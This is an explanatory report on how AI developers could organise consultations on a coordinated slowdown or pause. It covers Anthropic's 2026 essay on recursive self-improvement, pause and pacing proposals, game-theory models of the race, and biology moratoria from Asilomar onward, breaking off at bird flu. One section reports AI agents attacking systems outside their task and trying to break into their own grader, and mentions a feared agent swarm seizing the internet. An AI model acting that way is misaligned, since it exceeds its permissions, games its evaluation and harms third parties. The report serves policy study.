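# Consultations on collective AI restraint: how developers could organise talks with policymakers, civil society and rivals

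## Why rival AI developers would discuss a shared brake

Collective restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on development that several companies observe together, from a slower pace of improvement to a full stop. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, took up the idea. It said it would organise conversations among policymakers, researchers, civil society groups (organisations outside government and business) and rival AI companies about how they might coordinate. The promise comes at the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company.

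Their subject is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic did not claim to have reached that point, but it reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. An April 2026 trial bears more directly on research. Agents built on Claude worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a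 week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

From this evidence Anthropic concluded that AI development is probably heading towards substantial automation, with people still setting directions and judging results. It considered full recursive self-improvement plausible and a stall in progress unlikely. METR, which evaluates AI models, followed with an outside estimate in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and that it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the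 evidence that METR had found most useful, so anyone invited to discuss a brake would be relying on measurements that only the company can see in full.

### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

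A shared brake would be difficult to verify because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and the inputs to a training run have many innocent uses. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as a sign that verification is possible in principle. It conceded that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. The company expected that it would slow or pause if a working verification system existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

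Anthropic rejected the idea of pausing first. In its view, one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who is in front and would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it loosened its own safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). The argument is serious, but it comes from a company that would be at a disadvantage if it paused alone.

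Anthropic's promise to convene talks is only a few lines long. The company said it would hold conversations "in the coming months" and publish what came out of them, and it wanted help with questions about full recursive self-improvement and "better options for coordination and deliberation". It named no participants or outside chair, and did not say what would happen to the results. Scientific American described the plan as an effort to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, which is narrower than the essay's own wording. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) mentioned only a plan to engage lawmakers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) asked outright whether Anthropic was sincere about gaining input, and sceptics quoted in the press pointed out that the essay came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares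 to the public.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. A pause is a temporary stop to training, research or release, and its scope has to be specified. For example, a company could pause the training of larger models and keep selling the ones it has. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping development, and people who support it often oppose a pause.

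A consultation is an organised process that gathers views or drafts proposals and does not itself bind anyone. In a negotiation, the parties have authority to commit themselves, and they trade commitments that each expects the others to keep. A government imposes regulation on companies whether or not they agreed to it or took part in the talks. The conversations Anthropic promised are a consultation. If two developers signed a joint limit on training, that would be a negotiated agreement, and if a legislature then imposed the limit on every developer, that would be regulation. A company can attend a consultation, agree with everything said and go back to racing without breaking a commitment. Whether a consultation can still be useful depends on why the companies are racing.

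### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, both signed it. No developer paused, and the institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded". Musk founded a new AI developer, xAI, in 2023.

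By 2026, people inside the companies were making the request. Axios reported that OpenAI had published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, warning of danger if researchers did not share information about it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, because, they said, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies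 to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

The argument gained a concrete example that summer, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR published an investigation on 26 August. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader", the component that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The incident shows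 that agents at a leading developer coordinated attacks outside their instructions, but it does not establish his forecast. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe cases had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

His essay appeared on 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Besides the incident, Amodei gave as his reason that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He proposed three steps:

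1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is "legally challenging", since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and would need government support.
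3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Amodei described pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard a model, and having outsiders confirm the result. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study, and spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of the 2023 letter could answer that a brake takes years to build and that work on one should have begun before anyone needed it. Anthropic's own June remark about verification regimes taking decades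 supports that argument.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who head rival companies, backed the call on the day the essay came out, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing development, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. Endorsing a call is easy, however, and neither Musk's post nor Altman's remark, as Gibson reports them, included a limit, a date or a condition.

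### Two ways to describe the race

Developers may all race even when they would all be better off going slower, because no single company can slow the others by slowing itself. This collective action problem takes more than one form. In a simple case, two developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the prisoner's dilemma, each company most prefers to race while its rival restrains itself.

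| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by restraining. Talk alone cannot help here, because even if the two companies agree that 3 is better than 2 and promise restraint, each will still gain by breaking the promise.

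Inspection can reveal a breach, but deterring one also requires a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips. If the ranks are treated as amounts, racing against a restrained rival adds 1 point. A penalty of F points that inspectors impose with probability q removes the temptation only when q × F is greater than 1, so with a penalty of 2 points they must catch more than half of all breaches. Where companies face the same choice month after month, the threat of a renewed race can serve as the penalty. But that threat is weak if one undetected breach decides the contest, and Anthropic warned of this risk when it said that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

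The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, differs only in that each company ranks joint restraint first and racing ahead of a restrained rival second.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3 |
| A races | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B restrains, A prefers to restrain (4 against 3), and if B races, A prefers to race (2 against 1). Both companies may therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants, only because neither trusts the other to stop. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. The worse it is for A to be left behind, the more confident it must be that B will restrain. If pausing alone would be ruinous, with a payoff of −3 instead of 1, p must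 exceed five sixths.

In an assurance game, consultation and verification can be enough, because both raise p. Meetings can establish what restraint would involve and that each side prefers it. Schulman seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Game theorists use that term for something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. But even a company that intends to race does better if its rival holds back (3 against 2), so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Inspection is therefore needed to make such promises credible.

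### Which description fits the developers

Most of the public evidence fits a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game equally well. Two months after Anthropic's essay, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described companies including Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. In November, the Future of Life Institute (2026) made the charge against Anthropic in particular, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. A company races in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also races in an assurance game when it expects its rivals to race. The same goes for every refusal to pause alone. A developer's behaviour when it is sure that the others have stopped would distinguish the two games, but no developer has yet been in that position.

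The remaining evidence is stated intentions and money. Anthropic expected to join a verified slowdown, which is an assurance-game preference. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". He was speaking for himself, and employees do not set company policy, although some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* do. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to, and OpenAI delayed Astra. These actions count for a little more than words, but both cost much less than stopping a training programme would.

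The financial stakes suggest a prisoner's dilemma, because the more a sole lead is worth, the more tempting it is to keep going while others stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing a share offering and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Critics see this as an attempt to shape the rules to its own advantage. Salvaggio put the valuation Anthropic sought at $1.4 trillion.

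By contrast, a company that expects to lose control of its own systems gains little from reaching that point first, so it ranks joint restraint above every other outcome. Disputes about the evidence for danger therefore affect the prospects for agreement. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in a post quoted by Scientific American that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". A chief executive who shares that view has no reason to give up a lead, and one such company is enough to prevent joint restraint. If company A has assurance-game preferences and company B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too.

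Anthropic's case against pausing alone suggests that it believes it is in this mixed situation, or that nobody could check its pause. If every frontier developer had assurance-game preferences and could see what the others were doing, one company could stop first and the rest would follow, since each would then prefer 4 to 3. Pausing alone would hand the lead to a rival only if some rival preferred leading to stopping, or did not believe the pause was real. A consultation could help to find out which of these is the obstacle. Inspection could address disbelief, while a rival that wants the lead would have to be restrained by penalties or law.

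The answer may also depend on the kind of restraint proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but again argued for a slower pace. A developer can have assurance-game preferences about pacing and still reject a pause, even if all its rivals observe it.

### Whether the promised conversations took place

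News searches up to early December 2026 found no report that Anthropic had held the conversations it promised in June, no list of participants and no published result. Some may have taken place in private. Amodei's September essay and the replies to it were public declarations by company heads, not meetings where policymakers and civil society groups could question them. Anthropic set no deadline beyond "the coming months", so there is no specific date after which the promise would count as broken.

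## Deciding what the consultation must settle

People who agree that AI development should slow down often mean different things by it. Under Amodei's version of pacing, a developer could move on as soon as it had aligned and safeguarded its model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, so a developer that finished its safety work early might still have to wait. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what the word means in practice. He expects politicians to want a slowdown soon, and to use blunt measures, such as shutting down one or two companies, if nobody has prepared better ones.

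The convener, meaning the body that calls the consultation and sets its rules, can avoid much of this confusion by putting six questions on the agenda:

1. Which activities, and which companies, does the restraint cover?
2. What triggers it?
3. How long does it last?
4. What ends it?
5. Who decides that it starts and ends?
6. Who checks that everyone complies?

Anthropic's June essay raised most of these questions without answering them.

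### A draft agenda from 2023

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme that answers most of the list. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, still called it the most developed pause proposal three years later. It has five steps:

1. Developers, outside organisations or both test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
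2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on sale and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public notice or through a third party. They stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the investigation.
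5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

The 2023 open letter asked everyone to stop for six months, regardless of what their models could do. Under the coordinated pausing scheme, nobody stops until a model fails, and each new failure starts a new pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted the bar for failure to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they did not say where it should be. They also left open which models count as "similar", which determines how many companies have to stop. If "similar" means trained with about the same amount of computing, one failure could halt all frontier development. If the models must also share a design and training data, almost every rival could argue that its model is different.

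### Which activities to cover

Pausing particular models, as in *Coordinated pausing*, targets the known hazard without restricting the rest of the industry. However, Alaga and Schuett concede that developers could use the pause to improve their methods on smaller models. Capabilities might then jump when the pause ended and developers scaled those methods up.

Later proposals are meant to slow the research itself, for example by capping the share of computing that a company spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing and an independent auditor to verify the figures. In their sample disclosure, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19% and moves most of the difference to serving customers. A cap would cover experiments that a pause on one model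 would miss, and computing is comparatively easy to measure. But Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. A company could, for example, report capabilities work as safety research. The two also overlap. Alaga and Schuett note that training models on human feedback, a common safety technique, also makes them more capable.

A third option is to keep the newest models out of AI research for a while. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for this, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly and lets companies keep selling the new model in the meantime. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) judged compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research at once and a waiting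 period has longer-term benefits.

### What should trigger it

In *Coordinated pausing*, **a failed danger test** triggers a pause. This is easy to support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It is harder to agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous. Developers may also train their models to pass the tests, although secret test questions would make that harder.

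Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a stricter arrangement, in which a developer must halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Unclear evidence would therefore stop the work, whereas under *Coordinated pausing* the work continues until a test shows danger. Several of Westover's objections apply to both arrangements. Waiting to stop until a model is almost dangerous is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. There is no mature science for judging the risk, so commercial pressure could lead auditors to approve dangerous models. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and developers have a reason to avoid the most revealing tests. Outside testers could reduce that last problem if they chose the tests themselves, but they could not supply the missing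 science.

**A measured speed-up of AI research** could trigger a restraint before any model is dangerous. It also matches the worry behind Anthropic's essay better than a danger test does. But different measures produce very different figures. Besides the eightfold rise in code per engineer, Anthropic reported a survey of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. On a standard exercise in speeding up the training code for a small model, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. Any of these figures would have triggered an agreement set to take effect at a threefold speed-up, but METR's November estimate of a doubling would not have. Anthropic warned against reading its three figures as real gains in productivity or training speed.

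The agreement would therefore have to name both the measure and a fixed baseline. If it compared each year's pace with the previous year's, a company that had doubled its pace and then held it steady would soon appear not to have accelerated. The tests must also be hard enough to register further progress. METR said that Claude Mythos Preview was already near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

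**A serious incident** can serve as a trigger without anyone having to forecast it, and people outside the company can often see it. METR, for example, was able to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and publish the findings. But an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and it gives a company a reason to conceal any event that would stop its work. The definition of an incident also has to be right, because a trigger based on economic losses would have missed the Hugging Face attack, while one based on agents attacking systems outside their instructions would have caught it. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, but a rival could just as easily treat it as OpenAI's failure, so the text should specify whether one company's incident binds the others.

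These triggers can be combined. A speed-up could bring in a mild limit, and a failed test or an incident could bring in a stricter one. Westover would start now, without a trigger, for instance by barring models less than six months old from AI research. That avoids arguments about thresholds, but it requires all the participants to agree that the danger is already great enough, which is what they are most likely to disagree about.

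### How long it lasts and what ends it

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wording specifies a trigger, a scope, a length and an automatic end, but not who judges whether a model advances the frontier. Häggström criticises the wait as too short, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

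Forecasters have estimated how much delay such measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both used models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap comes from the same group. In the table, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, and an intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI progress as AI improves AI.

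| Restraint | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run starts six weeks late and other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before new models assist AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
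| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates concern different milestones and share most of their assumptions, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. Still, they suggest that what a restraint covers can matter more than how many weeks it lasts. In the model, delaying one training run by six weeks achieves almost nothing because research for the next AI model continues. Waiting periods have more effect, but researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide it.

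A restraint can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a condition. A date is predictable and easier for a company to accept, but the restraint then ends whether or not anything is safer. A condition ties the restraint to the problem, but the pause becomes a ban if nobody can meet the condition. Combining the two avoids both problems, because the restraint ends when developers meet the condition and otherwise lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

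The condition for resuming can be a test result or a list of completed work. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming harder and more varied than the one that started the pause. Otherwise a developer could train the model until it passed the test it had failed. A list of work suits a pause that began because of a speed-up or an incident, since there may be no failed test to retake. It also answers Amodei's question to supporters of the 2023 letter about what they would do with the extra time.

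### Who decides and who checks

*Coordinated pausing* comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who holds power over the pause.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
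| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing could begin immediately, since it needs no contract or law. Alaga and Schuett rank it last and would use it only as a stopgap, because money, prestige or national interest may outweigh public pressure. A pausing agreement is binding, but a company can pay the penalty instead of pausing. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership.

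They considered the shared auditor the most promising version for the near term. All the companies would face the same tests and thresholds, and outside testers tend to be less biased than a company's own. But one organisation would have the power to cost its clients billions of dollars. Letting each company hire its own auditor would spread that power but make the thresholds inconsistent, and a company that was behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up. In the long run they wanted a legal duty, which offers the strongest enforcement and is the only version that gives an elected government a part in the decision. However, legislation takes time, and companies may lobby to weaken it. Antitrust risk also varies between the versions, and Felstead finds it greatest for a formal agreement among developers.

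Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, which rest on "abstract plausibility considerations". They thought the scheme was probably insufficient alone, and that leading companies might trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back competitors. A company might also release a different version of a model from the one auditors approved, as happened with GPT-4. They played down the fear that a pause would let Chinese developers catch up, partly because those companies had less reason to build frontier models at the time. A convener should not rely on that 2023 judgement. Westover put the American lead at several months in November 2026, which leaves room for a pause of some weeks but not obviously for a year-long one.

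### Stating the mandate before inviting anyone

A consultation's mandate is the job that its participants have been given, and there are four main possibilities:

- **To inform.** The convener explains its plans and answers questions.
- **To advise.** Participants give their views, and the convener says what it will do with them.
- **To draft.** Participants write a text together, for others to adopt or reject.
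- **To secure commitments.** Participants arrive with authority to bind their organisations, and the meeting becomes a negotiation.

Each mandate calls for different people. A company that expects to give advice can send a safety researcher who speaks freely. If it expects to make a commitment, it will send an executive and a lawyer, who will say much less. If the participants will draft a text, organisers need to take more care to invite a balanced group, because anyone left out has no say in the wording.

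The convener should announce the consultation's mandate before it sends invitations. Suppose a meeting begins as an exchange of views and the convener produces a joint statement on the second day. A researcher sent by a company has no authority to sign it, and may already have revealed what the company would be willing to give up. An advocacy group that came to criticise the plan must either endorse the statement or walk out. Both will be warier of the next invitation. The convener should also state in the invitation who will respond to the results, and by when.

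Anthropic's June promise left the mandate unclear, so a rival company could not tell whether to send a researcher or a lawyer. Inviting others to "help answer" Anthropic's questions sounds like a request for advice, but creating better options for coordination could mean drafting an agreement.

### Turning "should we slow down?" into a brief

The brief below turns that question into a proposal that participants can accept, reject or amend. The numbers and the choice of METR are illustrative.

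| Item | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the developers named in this invitation adopt the limit below? If not, what would have to change? |
| Mandate | To advise. Attending commits nobody. The convener publishes the submissions and replies to them within 4 weeks. |
| Trigger | METR finds that any participant's models are improving at least twice as fast as in 2025, on tests chosen in advance. |
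| Scope | Every participant limits capabilities research to 30% of its computing. Customer service, safety research and security work continue. |
| Length | 12 weeks from METR's finding. |
| Exit condition | The limit ends at week 12 if every participant has passed agreed tests of its ability to monitor and stop its own AI agents. Otherwise it continues for up to 8 more weeks, then lapses unless the participants renew it. |
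| Decision-maker | METR decides whether the trigger and the exit condition have been met. |
| Checking | An audit firm inspects each participant's computing records. |

Participants can now work out what they would be agreeing to. On METR's November estimate, Anthropic may already be close to the trigger, so the limit could start almost immediately. A company like the one in Larsen and Dean's sample, which uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, would have to cut that share by about half. If progress were proportional to research computing, 12 weeks under the limit would delay progress by about six weeks. A campaigner might reasonably call that delay too short. A developer might object to having to slow down because a rival has sped up, and either could ask why METR should make the final decision. The convener can respond to each objection by changing a line of the brief.

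If a consultation asks only "Should AI development slow down?", participants have no specific proposal to amend. Amodei, who wants a waiting period of a few months, and Westover, who wants research curtailed immediately, followed by an international ban, could both answer yes. The convener could then report broad agreement without learning whether any company would accept a particular limit.

A question can also be too narrow because the convener has already settled the main point. If Anthropic asked how developers should implement a 14-day waiting period, a participant who wanted a six-month wait, or a cap on computing instead, would have no chance to propose it. If a convener has good reasons to fix the length in advance, it should say in the invitation that the length is fixed and ask for advice only on the details.

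Failing to specify when a pause would end causes a different problem. If developers are asked whether they will stop training similar models when one developer's model fails a danger test, a company cannot tell whether agreeing would mean stopping for six weeks or two years, so a cautious board will say no. If the companies do agree, they are likely to argue about when to restart. Alaga and Schuett expected that, without a rule, the other developers would want to resume before the one whose model had failed.

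## What research moratoria teach about scope and exit

Biologists have argued since the 1970s about when to stop risky research and when to restart it. In recombinant DNA, bird flu, heritable genome editing and mirror life, people who did the research or worked close to it consulted one another about a moratorium, or pause. Each group had to say what research would stop, but most said much less about what would allow it to restart.

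### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, so he held off. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, moved ahead quickly. By the summer of 1973 they had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. One scientist's pause had not slowed the field, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. But Cohen and Boyer then joined Berg in calling for a collective pause.

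The call appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, over eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

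The signatories asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". So the pause had a narrow scope, an exit condition and a rough date for discussing whether it had been met.

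The National Library of Medicine says that all scientists observed the pause. This claim is hard to confirm because the letter provided for no inspections and the library is part of NIH, which later wrote the rules.

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. They invited people who did this research or were considering it, along with experts on its hazards, and did not seek official representatives of governments or agencies.

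The participants could have voted simply to lift the pause or keep it. Instead they agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, sets out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
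| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and bacteria that researchers have rigorously tested |

Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment, while cloning primate DNA needed moderate containment. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

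Weakened bacteria made this compromise possible. Participants realised during the meeting that they could breed strains unable to survive in the wild, and some spent their free time there designing them. For one class of experiment, the guidelines NIH issued in mid-1976 required strains in which, on average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

For most experiments, the pause lasted seven months. The official guidelines took about sixteen months more, and in the meantime individual scientists were supposed to follow the Asilomar proposals. NIH funded the vast majority of the work, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could amend the rules accordingly. The episode is good evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause, though not that this one averted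 a disaster.

### The people who were not at Asilomar

Ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subjects on the Asilomar programme, but the summary statement deals almost entirely with laboratory precautions and research priorities. It briefly mentions that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but it doesn't recommend what the technique should be used for. Apart from the journalists, the public was not represented at the meeting.

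That omission caused trouble for the scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA. In June and July 1976 the city council held two hearings before overflow audiences, then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to the riskier experiments. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter of an activist group complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides of the hearings, and that the halt left out experiments many scientists considered just as dangerous. The chapter wanted a national moratorium that also covered industry and the military, lasting until there were democratic procedures for deciding, a reassessment of the risks and safer alternative techniques, but there was no way to tell when those conditions would be met.

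The council also set up a review board of residents. The city manager rejected the suggestion that it should combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens (City of Cambridge, 1976). Science for the People reported that none of the members was a research scientist. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It concluded unanimously that the work could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by 90 days while the council considered its findings, but had to settle for 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*.

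On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure, and the most hazardous experiments were illegal. (The National Library of Medicine's history says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, which overlooks Cambridge.)

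The residents thus reached nearly the same technical judgement as the scientists, but they added a legal duty, a local committee that could visit laboratories, and a community representative on each institution's own committee. Researchers had to go through a second pause before these were in place. Had Asilomar included residents like these, the dispute might have been shorter, though Harvard's building plans would probably have caused some argument anyway. McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980) that the council had since revived the board to examine commercial manufacturing.

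### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. A US advisory board recommended that journals withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

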